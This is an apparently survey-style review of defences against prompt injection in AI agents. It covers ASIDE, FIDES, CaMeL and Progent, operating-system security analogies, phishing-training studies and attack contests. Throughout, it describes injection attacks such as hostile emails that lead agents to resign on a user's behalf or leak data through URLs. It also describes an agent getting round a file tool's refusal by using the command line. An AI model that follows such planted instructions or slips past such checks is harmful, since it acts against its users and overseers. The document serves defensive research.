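The evidence that models confuse sources is strong, but it is harder to show how much of each attack's success the confusion explains, because the wording around a command could also make it more persuasive in other ways. The perceived role did predict success even among settings that all attributed the command to the user, which makes the team's explanation more likely. They tested models with about 20 to 120 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently.

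These results support David C's account of existing models. The paper tested models that get information about sources only from tags in the text, and it leaves open whether a different design could give models a firmer boundary between trusted and untrusted text. Willison (2026) took the results to confirm that models can't distinguish the two at all, which is a stronger claim than the paper makes.

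### Marking data inside the model

*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) tried such a design. A language model first converts each token into a long list of numbers, called an embedding. An ordinary model gives a token the same embedding whether it comes from the developer's instructions or a stranger's email, so it can distinguish the two only by the surrounding text. ASIDE gives every token a second embedding for use in data. It replaces each pair of numbers (a, b) in the original embedding with (−b, a), which rotates the pair by 90 degrees. The new embedding is as long as the original and at right angles to it, since a × (−b) + b × a = 0.

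The application decides which embedding to use. An email program, for example, would mark the contents of every email as data. Nothing written in an email can change this marking, so ASIDE reproduces the first half of a parameterised query. ASIDE is a counterexample to the claim by Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan, in a 2025 essay quoted by Willison (2025), that no mechanism exists to mark the privileges of tokens, although it marks only whether a token is data.

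The team added the rotation to six existing models with 7 to 13 billion parameters and trained them on about 52,000 ordinary examples with no attacks. For comparison, they trained the same models without the rotation, using special symbols and a written explanation to show which text was data. ASIDE raised the separation score by 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points, with little change in answer quality. The table shows the average success rate of indirect prompt injection across the six models.

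| Collection of attacks | Symbols and explanation only | ASIDE |
|---|---|---|
| BIPIA, text tasks | 14.7% | 4.9% |
| BIPIA, programming tasks | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| StruQ, inputs like the training data | 45.6% | 28.1% |
| StruQ, inputs unlike the training data | 45% | 36% |

The results behind these averages varied widely. On the third collection, ASIDE reduced the success rate from 33.4% to 9.6% for a Mistral model but only from 43.3% to 41.3% for Llama 3.1. On the fourth, attacks succeeded more often against the smaller of the two Llama 2 models with ASIDE (50.2%) than without it (45.3%). None of these collections tests ASIDE against adaptive attacks, and StruQ and SecAlign had also done well on fixed collections.

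Two further experiments suggest that the rotation itself was responsible for the improvement. The first tracked a pattern in Llama 3.1's activations that usually indicates an instruction. The pattern appeared on 39% of the tokens of instructions planted in data in the ordinary model, and on 15% in the ASIDE model. The second experiment gave the planted instructions the embeddings meant for real ones, and the ASIDE model followed them almost twice as often. An earlier method, ISE, adds a learned vector to each data token instead of rotating it. This marked the data just as clearly at first, but the distinction faded in later layers, and ISE gave little or no protection on average.

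ASIDE therefore answers part of the NCSC's objection. A model can receive a distinction between instructions and data that no attacker can forge, and can be trained to use it. But a database cannot run a search term as a command, whereas the ASIDE models still followed more than a quarter of the planted instructions in the third collection. The marking identifies where the text came from but does not prevent the model from acting on it. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) similarly says that the difficulty with labels in general is making them effective "rather than merely decorative". Researchers are still trying other designs, such as the learned attention gates proposed in *Heads of Security* (2026).

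Pant and colleagues claim to have proved that no defence inside an ordinary model can be perfect. One part of their argument concerns the best possible guess about whether a piece of text is trusted, based only on the numbers that represent it inside the model. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

error = ½ × (1 − TV),

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two kinds of text produce the same distribution of numbers and 1 if their numbers never overlap. With a TV of 0.9, even the best guess would be wrong 5% of the time. For single words in an ordinary model, overlap is certain, because "the" has the same embedding everywhere. But a model doesn't judge words singly, and for the later calculations that combine them, the paper assumes overlap instead of proving it. ASIDE also removes the overlap at the start. A simple probe could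 tell its data tokens from its instruction tokens perfectly at that stage.

A second part of the argument, which is harder to rebut, is that training can cover only a limited number of examples, while an attacker can express the same content in unlimited ways. Training alone therefore can't guarantee that a change of wording will never affect a decision such as whether to use a tool. This doesn't show how often attacks will succeed, since even a defence that fails once in a billion attempts lacks that guarantee. Pant and colleagues exempt systems that enforce the separation between instructions and data by construction, for example by letting a separate program decide which actions to allow.

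McHugh argues that the comparison with SQL injection is more useful for describing attacks than for stopping them. He divides prompt injections into parts, much as analysts do with conventional exploits, so that different organisations can compare incidents. Even for description, the comparison needs adjusting, because many different wordings can lead a model to take the same action. He therefore advises analysts to classify attacks by what they are meant to achieve rather than by their exact text.

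### What a complete fix would leave unsolved

Parameterised queries did not make web applications secure by themselves. Suppose that a shop's website looks up invoices like this:

```
SELECT total FROM invoices
WHERE number = ?
```

No visitor can turn this query into a different command. But the program also needs authorisation, a check that this person may see this record. Without that check, a customer who types another customer's invoice number will see that customer's bill, even though the database ran the query as the programmer intended.

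*Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Tallam, 2026) applies the same point to agents. It considers a company where no agent can be tricked. One agent retrieves a set of records, a second retrieves another, and a third combines them into an answer for an employee. The software still has to determine whether each agent was entitled to its records, whether the third may see both sets, and whether the employee may see the result. Permissions can also change while the agents are working. According to Tallam, a common view in the industry is instead that only familiar security problems will remain once instructions are separated from data.

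Combining records can also reveal private information. A list of sick days without names and a staff rota may each be harmless, but together they can show who was ill. The answer could therefore disclose something the employee has no right to know, even if each retrieval was properly authorised. Tallam works for a company that sells AI systems to businesses and so has an interest in presenting this as a problem that needs new infrastructure. The problem exists regardless of that interest, since human staff who combine records can cause the same disclosure, and no equivalent of the parameterised query prevents it.

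## Operating-system protection as a model for securing AI agents

One of an operating system's main jobs is to decide who may do what with which data, which is the problem Tallam raises for agents. An operating system runs programs that nobody has checked, some of them hostile, and limits the damage by requiring each program to get permission before it opens a file or uses the network. The NCSC similarly advises limiting what a successful prompt injection can do. Several groups have therefore begun restricting the model as an operating system restricts a program, rather than relying on it to refuse bad instructions.

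### The confused deputy

In 1988 the programmer Norm Hardy described an accident with a compiler on a shared computer. Users could name a file where the compiler would write debugging information. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a system directory, so it had permission to write there, which ordinary users did not. The same directory held the customers' bills. A user named the billing file as the place for debugging information, and the compiler overwrote the bills.

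The operating system had worked as designed. It checked whether the compiler was allowed to write to the billing file, and it was. But the compiler was acting partly for its owner and partly for the user, and had no way to show which of them each action was for. Hardy called such a program a confused deputy. He favoured fixing the problem with capabilities, which are unforgeable tokens that each identify a file and grant the right to use it. If users have to hand over a token instead of a file name, they can't direct the compiler to the billing file, because they have no token for it.

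*Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent is also a confused deputy if it forwards the user's mail because a stranger told it to in a message. The agent is harder to fix than the compiler because it may take an instruction from any sentence it reads. Outsiders could mislead the compiler only through a file name, so its programmer knew where to add a check.

### Saltzer and Schroeder's principles

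In 1975, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out eight principles for protecting information in computers, and added two from physical security that they thought applied less well to computers. *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (Papernot, 2018) looks for a machine-learning counterpart to each of the ten.

| Principle | What it asks of a designer | One of Papernot's counterparts |
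|---|---|---|
| Economy of mechanism | Keep the protective part small and simple | Careful training on adversarial examples can beat elaborate defences |
| Fail-safe defaults | Refuse access unless a rule permits it | Give no answer when the model's confidence is low |
| Complete mediation | Check every access | Control access to the model, and verify its data |
| Open design | Do not depend on a secret design | Attackers can copy a hidden model by studying its answers |
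| Separation of privilege | Require two keys instead of one | Train several models on independent data to limit poisoning |
| Least privilege | Give each part only the access its task needs | Remove access to the training data after training |
| Least common mechanism | Share as little as possible between users | Use a robust, costly model only for untrusted queries |
| Psychological acceptability | Make protection easy to use correctly | Explain an answer by showing similar training examples |
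| Work factor | Compare the cost of an attack with the attacker's resources | Keep changing what an intrusion detector measures |
| Compromise recording | Keep reliable evidence of breaches | Trace a wrong answer to the training examples behind it |

Some of these counterparts are much weaker than the originals. An operating system that refuses requests by default has a list of what it permits, while a model that abstains when its confidence is low relies only on a confidence score, which Papernot notes attackers can manipulate. He also pointed out that it is easy to say a classifier should do its task and nothing else, but nobody knew how to state this precisely enough for a program to check. Later work on agents avoids this difficulty by using rules that govern actions, such as sending mail, instead of the model's answers.

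Papernot found one case in which the two fields require opposite approaches. Combining different models can improve security, but running different versions of an operating system in one network adds complexity and generally makes security worse. His example of a useful combination is PATE, a privacy method that divides sensitive records into separate sets, trains one model on each, and has the models vote on an answer. Because the sets are separate, each person's record can influence only one vote.

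Voting probably explains the difference, because an attacker has to change many votes to change the answer but can enter a network through one neglected computer. The benefit depends on the models failing separately. It would be smaller against adversarial examples, since an image altered to fool one model often fools others.

### Moving the checks outside the model

Papernot also considered putting a reference monitor in front of a model to reject hostile queries, but thought it would be difficult, partly because many services barely check who is asking. For agents, the monitor is easier to place, because it can go between the model and its tools. A model produces only text, so other software has to carry out any action it requests, such as sending an email, and can block the request instead.

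A 1972 report by James Anderson for the US Air Force gave three requirements for a reference monitor. Programs must be unable to bypass it or alter it, and it must be small enough for people to verify. Li and colleagues checked agent defences against these requirements. Rules in the system prompt fail all three, because the model may ignore them, hostile text in the same context may override them, and nobody can verify what effect they will have. Software that intercepts tool calls can meet the first two, and it can meet the third if its rules are simple enough to check in advance.

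*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) compares AI agents to operating systems component by component. The model corresponds to an untrusted user. The runtime, which assembles the model's context and carries out its requests, corresponds to the kernel, the privileged core of an operating system. Tools correspond to system calls, the fixed set of requests that programs can make to the kernel, and the context corresponds to memory. A well-designed operating system limits the damage when a user falls for a phishing message, and Pirch and colleagues want the runtime to do the same when somebody deceives the model.

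Other researchers give the model a different role in the analogy. Li and colleagues treat it as the processor and the surrounding software as the operating system, and they cite earlier proposals that made the model the kernel. Whether the model is the kernel matters because everything else depends on the kernel behaving predictably. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues point out in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) that a model does not behave predictably. Whether the model is called a user or a processor matters less, since both versions put the checks outside it.

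### A stranger's email and a payment

The monitor still needs a rule for telling a user's request from a stranger's. Kenneth Biba's integrity model of 1977 gives every program and every piece of data a level of trust. In one version of the model, a program's level drops when it reads something less trustworthy, and it may not change anything above its own level. If i(s) is the level of program s and i(o) that of an item o, then

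- after s reads o, i(s) becomes the smaller of i(s) and i(o);
- s may write to o only if i(s) ≥ i(o).

Suppose there are two levels, trusted and untrusted, and a user asks an assistant to check the day's mail for anything urgent. The software might then proceed as follows:

1. It labels the user's request trusted. The context contains nothing else except the developer's instructions, so the context is trusted too.
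2. The model asks to read the mail. The monitor allows this.
3. The mail tool returns a message from a stranger and labels it untrusted. The message enters the context, and the label of the whole context drops to untrusted.
4. The message says that an invoice is overdue and the assistant must pay it at once. The model believes this and requests a payment.
5. The request came from an untrusted context, so the monitor labels it untrusted. The policy allows payments only on trusted requests, and the monitor refuses.

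The monitor's rule does not depend on whether the message is hostile, so the stranger cannot get around it with clever wording. For the same reason, the monitor would also block the assistant from paying a genuine invoice that arrived by email, even if the user had asked it to. After one untrusted message, an assistant under this simple rule can do very little until it restarts with an empty context.

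### FIDES: hiding text from the model

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that tries to keep the security of this rule while letting the agent complete more legitimate tasks. FIDES labels data for secrecy as well as trust. A secrecy label lists the people who may read something. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan another, only Bob and Carol may read a text that draws on both. The monitor blocks a message if any recipient is missing from the list. Secrecy labels limit what a successful injection can leak, but they would not stop an unwanted payment.

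FIDES keeps untrusted text out of the model's context so that the context's label isn't lowered. When a tool returns such text, the software stores it under a name, and the model sees only the name. If a user asks the assistant to send the three latest emails to a colleague, the model can request the emails, receive a name for them, and put that name in the body of a message to the colleague. The model never reads the emails, so nothing in them can change the recipient. If the user wants a summary instead, a separate model without tools reads the emails, and the software stores its summary under another name.

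Some tasks require the main model to learn something from the text before it can choose an action. For these tasks, FIDES can limit the separate model to a fixed form of answer. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, and a choice among eight options carries at most three, which is too little for a new instruction. A policy may therefore let the answer influence an action. A stranger who can change the answer could still cause harm, for example by making a fake invoice pass as genuine.

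Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks with attacks planted in the data. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack. With the policy checks switched off, attacks succeeded against every design they tried, including FIDES, so hiding text was not enough. With the policies enforced, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent when both used the model GPT-4o, and 16% more with o1, a model trained to reason at length. With the checks off, FIDES completed 6.3% fewer tasks than the basic agent, so the extra machinery reduced performance even when it blocked nothing.

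### CaMeL: writing the program first

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) presents CaMeL, which sets an agent's plan before the agent reads any untrusted text. One model writes a short program to carry out the user's request, and an interpreter runs it. When a step requires reading an email, a second model without tools extracts what the program needs, such as a date. The email cannot add a step to the program, much as a search term cannot add a command to a parameterised query.

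It could still supply a false value, such as the wrong address for a message. The interpreter therefore attaches to each value a record of its source and permitted readers, and checks these records before every tool call. CaMeL calls the records capabilities, after the tokens Hardy favoured, although they are closer to labels.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and that no attack within CaMeL's threat model succeeded. CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens. The loss of seven percentage points is modest for this kind of protection, but developers also have to rebuild the agent around CaMeL's interpreter.

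### Progent: permissions for one task

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) applies least privilege to each task separately and has a language model write the rules. It is easier to add to an existing agent because it checks only the names of tools and the values the model passes to them, and does not follow data through the system. The paper's example begins with a user asking an agent to carry out the to-do list in a certain email.

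1. From the user's request, the model writes a policy that permits only a search for that email.
2. The list says to summarise recent mail and post the summary on Slack, a workplace chat service. The model proposes permission to read mail and post messages. These are new powers, so they need approval.
3. The agent learns the user's Slack name, and the model proposes limiting posts to that name. This only removes powers, so it takes effect at once.
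4. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The policy includes no permission to send email, so Progent blocks the request. The agent carries on and posts the summary.

If A(P) is the set of tool calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ can replace P without human approval only if A(P′) is a subset of A(P). A logic program called a solver checks this without using a model. Cohen's proof that perfect virus detection is impossible does not apply here, because the policies are simple conditions rather than arbitrary programs. Even if a hostile email deceives the model that writes the rules, the agent cannot gain new permissions unless somebody approves them.

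On AgentDojo, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%, and Shi and colleagues report that the agent remained about as useful. On another benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. To imitate a careless user, the researchers had the software approve every request for new powers, so the experiments do not test the guarantee that powers grow only with approval. The results depend on how well the model GPT-4o wrote the rules. Most of the gain on AgentDojo came from the rules it wrote at the start, when it had seen only the user's request. Those rules alone reduced the attack success rate to 2.5%.

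A more careful person in charge could make the same mechanism stronger but more trouble to use. Only 6% of policy updates in the AgentDojo tests needed approval. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) raises the concern that hostile text in a tool's output could lead to looser rules. Progent's solver would detect the loosening, but the person who receives the approval request still has to recognise that it is bad.

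### A small test by an attacker who knows the defence

AgentDojo's attacks are fixed in advance. Nasr and colleagues had examined twelve defences that looked strong against attacks of this kind. Narisetty and colleagues therefore wrote an attack aimed at Progent's weakest component, the model that updates its rules. They disguised the harmful action as a routine step the user had already authorised, hoping the model would permit it. In similar tests that Shi and colleagues had run with GPT-4o, about 0.5% to 4.2% of attacks succeeded. Narisetty and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, both as the agent and to write the rules.

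| Application | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office work | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average attack success | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| Average share of user's tasks completed | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

Progent withstood the attack, but in an undemanding test that used a single attack template, eight user tasks in each application and a weak agent. The office tasks provide no evidence about Progent, because the agent ignored the planted instructions even without a defence. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that disguising the instruction also made it less forceful, so the agent was less likely to follow it. They did not try an attack that uses only actions the policy already permits. They are open about these limits, but they work for LaunchSafe, a company that builds security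 tools on the same approach.

The agent completed far fewer tasks with Progent than without it, and each task took about 15 times as many calls to the model. Shi and colleagues had seen little loss of usefulness when GPT-4o wrote the rules. A weaker model may write worse rules, in which case the design needs a good model to be useful but not to be secure.

### Agents in use

Agents already in use have few of these protections. Pirch and colleagues tested OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant with access to its user's files, accounts and command line, and three similar agents. They tried 16 kinds of attack, mostly with the recommended default settings, and counted an attack as successful if it worked within three trials. All 16 succeeded against OpenClaw. Seven succeeded against IronClaw, which its developers designed for security, but some of the other nine did not apply because IronClaw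 lacks the features they target.

None of the four agents kept one user's data from another, and none prevented unauthorised messages to outsiders. Operating systems have standard remedies for both problems, such as separate memory for each process and filters on outgoing traffic. Proper sandboxes, which limit the files and other resources a program can reach, usually stopped the attacks they were meant to stop, and the failures came where agents lacked such protections.

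Li and colleagues looked for such gaps by checking current software-writing agents for 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks. Only 11 were present in essentially the same form, and 65 were missing, most of them protections. They judged 84 of the mechanisms from documents and design. They tested 25 in experiments on Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, which changed their verdict on two.

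In one experiment, an agent's file tool refused to write to a protected location, but the agent could make the same change through its command line. The file tool's check worked correctly but did not protect the location, because it did not apply to the command line. "The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" (1975) describes the principle of complete mediation, which requires checking every access to every object. The principle is as important for agents as it was for computer systems then.

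Li and colleagues also list five problems for which they found no ready-made defence in operating systems. For instance, an agent may keep its activity log in files that it can alter, and it may get the time from a tool that could return a false one. The agents accepted the false time in all 15 trials that tested this. These two problems look more like missing engineering than deep differences, since a developer could keep the log and the clock out of the agent's reach. It is harder to find an old counterpart for tokens, because they are a computing resource that the agent's owner pays for directly, so an attacker who makes the agent waste them costs the owner money.

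An agent's security depends on both the model and the system around it. In *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens*, Niu, Qu and colleagues (2026) ran 406 attack tasks on three agent platforms with five models. With GPT-5.4, moving from OpenClaw to a hardened version, SeClaw, reduced the attack success rate from 70% to 22%, partly because SeClaw had removed some of the features under attack. With Claude Opus 4.6, the rate was already about 22% on OpenClaw and hardly changed. But malicious plugins, which run inside the agent's own software, succeeded every time on platforms without protection against them, regardless of the model.

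### Tasks without a fixed program

The operating-system analogy is weakest when someone has to specify what the agent may do. A phone app has a fixed purpose. Its developer lists the permissions it needs, and an analyst can check that list against the code. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that an agent has neither a developer who knows the task nor a program to examine, because the model works out the steps as it goes.

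In their example, a user asks an agent to comment on a numbered issue in GitLab, a service for software projects, to say that the work is finished. The agent should be able to open that issue and write in its comment box, and do nothing else. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent needs different permissions. Starting again with an empty context would be safe but would lose what the agent had learned. Keeping the context means working out the new permissions while untrusted text is present.

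Few users would write such rules themselves, so Progent uses a model to write them. Part of the system that was supposed to be independent of models then depends on one, though the solver limits the harm the model can do. The other obvious solution is to ask the user for permission. Pirch and colleagues expect this to cause the same problem as on phones, where people tire of requests and approve too many.

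Users also sometimes want an agent to follow outside instructions. An agent has to follow a tool's documentation to use the tool, and a user may ask it to complete a to-do list in an email. Christodorescu and colleagues compare this to software that loads extra code while it is running. Web browsers do this constantly, and manage the risk by recording which site each piece of code came from and limiting what that code can access. Agents, however, seldom have reliable information about where an instruction came from.

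Some agents don't give the monitor a meaningful action to check. An agent that operates a browser may produce only clicks and keystrokes, and no sensible policy could specify which points on the screen it may click. A system called ceLLMate therefore checks the messages that the browser sends to websites, where a payment looks different from a search. It needs information from each site's developers to do this.

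### Wrong labels and permitted leaks

A monitor that relies on labels can make wrong decisions when the labels are wrong. Most designs treat whatever the user types as trusted, but Willison points out that a user may paste in text from a stranger. The monitor will then accept the stranger's instructions as the user's. Narisetty and colleagues report that when a label is forgotten, the deployed form of FIDES treats the data as trusted, the opposite of Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe default.

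Correct labels do not stop every leak. Suppose an agent reads a confidential medical file, then opens one public web page if a test was positive and another if it was negative. Neither request contains any text from the file, but anyone who can see which page the agent opened learns the result. FIDES deliberately leaves such indirect leaks uncovered because, as Costa and colleagues explain, blocking them would mean forbidding nearly every publicly visible action after the agent had read a secret. The CaMeL paper demonstrates two working leaks of this general kind against its own system. Operating systems have the same weakness, so the analogy holds here.

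Several harmless permissions can also add up to a harmful one. In *AgenticOS*, a design proposal from the technology company Tencent, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that may read an internal service, summarise what it finds and write a report. Each step is permitted, but together they may leak company secrets. *AgenticOS* attributes this to a mismatch, because people authorise tasks while operating systems grant access to files and networks. The proposed system would make an agent declare its task in advance, then allow it only the operations that the task needs. The declaration still has to be right, and the proposal assumes that it comes from someone trustworthy.

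An agent can produce harmful text without taking any privileged action. Progent does not protect against an email that leads the agent to recommend the attacker's product, because the user asked for a recommendation. CaMeL likewise is not designed to prevent misleading summaries. In the payment example, the monitor blocked the assistant from paying the stranger's invoice, but the assistant can still tell the user that the invoice is genuine and overdue. The user, who is authorized to make the payment, may then pay it.

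## Social engineering as a model for deceived AI agents

Social engineering means deceiving or pressuring someone into giving away information or doing something harmful, such as paying a false invoice. Phishing is social engineering by email or fake website. Companies have never found a way to make their staff immune to it, so they also limit what any one employee can do. OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, has proposed treating AI agents the same way.

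### OpenAI's comparison with customer service

In October 2025 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser with an agent that can click and type for its user. That December, OpenAI wrote in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) that prompt injection, like scams on the web, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". In OpenAI's demonstration, a user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, but the agent found a hostile email in the inbox and sent the user's boss a letter of resignation instead.

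OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) develops the comparison between prompt injection and social engineering. Early attacks could be as simple as a command to AI agents in a Wikipedia article. As models became better at ignoring such commands, attackers added plausible stories. In an attack that outside researchers reported in 2025, an email was written as a follow-up to a meeting about restructuring. It listed ordinary office tasks and also claimed that the reader's assistant had permission to send an employee's details to an outside service. The attack worked in 50% of tests in which the user asked for research on the day's emails about a new employee.

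A filter that looks for suspicious commands will find little in an email like this. Judging the email requires knowing whether the meeting took place and whether the company really uses that service. OpenAI therefore considers this task as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context, and says that filters usually miss fully developed attacks. This may be too pessimistic for known types of attack. *The Framing Gap* (2026) reports a detector that caught every variant of the attack it studied with no false alarms, though these variants were not designed to evade the detector.

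OpenAI models its remedy on the controls a company places on a customer-service employee who can give refunds and gift cards. The employee spends all day listening to outsiders, some of whom lie about a missing refund or make threats. The company gives the employee rules but expects that somebody will sometimes get around them, so it also uses software to cap the refunds a customer can receive and flag possible phishing emails. OpenAI advises developers to give an agent the same controls they would place on a human employee in its position.

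### Sources, sinks and Safe Url

OpenAI decides where to put controls using source-sink analysis, an established method in software security. A source is any way for an attacker to influence the system, and a sink is an ability that becomes dangerous in the wrong circumstances. For a mail assistant, the sources include incoming messages and web pages, and the sinks include sending mail and opening links. An attacker needs both, so a developer can look for every route from a source to a sink and add a check to each. Least privilege helps by removing sinks that the task doesn't need.

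Safe Url guards one sink, the opening of web addresses. An address can carry data as well as a destination, and websites commonly keep a log of the addresses that visitors request. An attacker who gets an agent to request an address containing a secret can then read the secret in the log. The user may notice nothing, because the request can happen in the background while a page loads an image. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes the check:

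1. A crawler records the addresses of public web pages, as a search engine does. It has no access to users' conversations or accounts.
2. When the agent is about to open an address, the software looks for that exact address in the crawler's records.
3. If the address is there, the agent opens it. Somebody published the address independently of this conversation, so it probably contains none of the user's secrets.
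4. If the address is not there, the software tells the agent to try another site or asks the user for permission.

OpenAI considered a list of trusted websites instead, but a trusted site may forward visitors to an untrusted one. A strict list would also produce many false alarms, and people would learn to click through warnings without thinking. Safe Url has some of this problem too, because users have to confirm every link to websites that opt out of OpenAI's catalogue.

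Like the monitor in the payment example, the check works without recognising the deception, but the agent can still believe false claims on a page. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, by a security researcher who reported this kind of leak to OpenAI in 2023, calls Safe Url a significant improvement but not a complete solution. An agent can still leak a little information through which public page it opens, as in the earlier medical file example. A check also protects only the products that use it, and OpenAI's macOS and iOS apps at first lacked an earlier version.

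### How much training protects people

If training made people reliably resistant to deception, companies would have less need for such limits. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues tested this at UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre. Over eight months in 2023, the centre sent each of 19,789 employees about one simulated phishing email a month, using ten different messages. Anyone who clicked the link failed the test.

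The centre randomly divided the employees into five groups of about 3,950. In the control group, those who clicked saw an ordinary error page. In the other four, they saw a lesson, either a page to read or an interactive exercise, and either general or about the email that had just fooled them. The centre also varied the order of the messages, so that fewer clicks on an easy-to-spot message late in the study would not look like a benefit of training.

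On average, the trained groups' failure rate was only 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's. The choice of message had a much larger effect, as these five examples show.

| Subject of the message | Clicked, no training | Clicked, average of trained groups |
|---|---|---|
| Outlook password | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| Login account | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| Benefits enrolment | 9.0% | 6.8% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 18.3% |
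| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 30.8% |

By the end, 56% of the employees had clicked at least once, up from 9.7% after the first month. The average failure rate per message was about 12.7%. If every employee had failed each of eight messages independently at that rate, 66% would have clicked at least once. The real figure is not far below this, so the failures were mostly spread across many employees rather than concentrated in a small, careless group that the centre could have found and retrained.

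The lessons may have done little because few employees studied them. Over half of the sessions lasted less than ten seconds, and employees completed only 24%. Those who completed an interactive lesson were about 19% less likely to fail later, but they may have been more careful to begin with. An earlier study of about 14,000 employees, *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), found no benefit from voluntary lessons of this kind and some signs of harm. Both studies show that the usual corporate training teaches people very little about spotting phishing, but they don't show that people can't learn to spot it.

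### Where models differ from employees

One message can fool many copies of a model, because the copies share the same weights. The best evidence comes from a public contest described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026), in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to inject instructions into 13 models. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in the agent's final answer. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

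When the organisers repeated a selection of successful attacks, those that had worked against a Claude or GPT model worked again on the same model at least half the time. By comparison, the most convincing email at the medical centre fooled 31% of its recipients. Copies of a model do not always fail together, because their answers vary, but they do so more often than those employees did. The 44 selected attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 also succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time against each of the other models, including those from other companies.

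How often an AI agent can be deceived affects how a company should set its limits. Suppose a shop lets each clerk refund up to $50 without a supervisor, and a false story works on one clerk in ten. A fraudster who tells it 1,000 times can get $5,000. If the story works half the time on an AI agent with the same limit, the fraudster can get $25,000, so the shop also needs a limit on total refunds.

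Attackers can also rehearse on an AI agent, whereas a company's staff would probably be on guard after hundreds of attempts. Contest participants made an average of 585 attempts each and could see the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging. The number of successful attacks rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, even for the stronger models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), about an earlier contest, found that attackers could adapt some existing attacks to new situations with little effort. Contest participants had an easier task than real attackers, because they could see the conversation that their text would enter.

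Defenders can also rehearse attacks on an exact copy of an agent, which no company could do with an employee. OpenAI trained a language model to attack the Atlas agent by trial and error. The attacking model proposes a prompt injection, a simulator shows how the agent would react, and the model revises the injection and tries again. The attacking model has access to the agent's full reasoning, which OpenAI does not show to outsiders.

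A model doesn't tire, but this may be a smaller advantage than it seems. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) compared how people and agents respond to dark patterns, which are web designs that steer visitors into choices they did not intend, such as buying a preselected extra. People mostly failed through habit and mental shortcuts, whereas agents failed because they concentrated on finishing the task. Not tiring doesn't prevent that mistake, so an agent can make it every time.

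Studies disagree about whether agents are easier to manipulate than people. *DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) found that dark patterns on 600 generated pages worked on agents in 60% to 79% of attempts and on people in 31%. In *SusBench* (2025), however, people avoided 67.5% of dark patterns and the best agent avoided 68.3%. The studies may differ partly because Cuvin and colleagues had an agent try each generated page and used the results to make the traps harder to avoid. But they found a similar gap between agents and people on 100 tasks from real websites, so this can't be the whole explanation.

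In *DECEPTICON*, the share of traps that worked rose from 38% to 71% when Gemini 2.5 Flash could use 16,384 reasoning tokens instead of 256. With the smaller limit, the agent neither finished the task nor fell for the trap in at least 46% of attempts. Some of the increase may therefore come from more agents getting far enough to encounter the trap.

Developers can retrain a model once and replace every copy, whereas an employer has to teach each employee separately. OpenAI trained a new version of the Atlas agent on the attacks it had found and released it to all users. The announcement does not include failure rates from before and after the retraining, and adaptive attacks have beaten other models trained to resist injection. A warning in the system prompt also reaches every copy. Cuvin and colleagues tried one that defined dark patterns and gave examples, but it made the traps only 12%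 less effective on average. A second model that pointed out the trap on each page reduced their effectiveness by 28.6%.

### Human error or technical flaw

The Decoder, in *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved*, calls it misleading to compare prompt injection to scams. Scams exploit inattention, trust and time pressure in people, whom a company can train, whereas prompt injection exploits a technical flaw that OpenAI is responsible for fixing, which is that language models can't reliably distinguish their user's instructions from anyone else's. The article argues that the comparison shifts responsibility to users or implies that deceived agents are acceptable because people get deceived too. In Nolan (2025), *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, the security researcher Charlie Eriksen similarly doubts that hunting for attacks will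 be enough without clearer boundaries on whose instructions an agent should follow.

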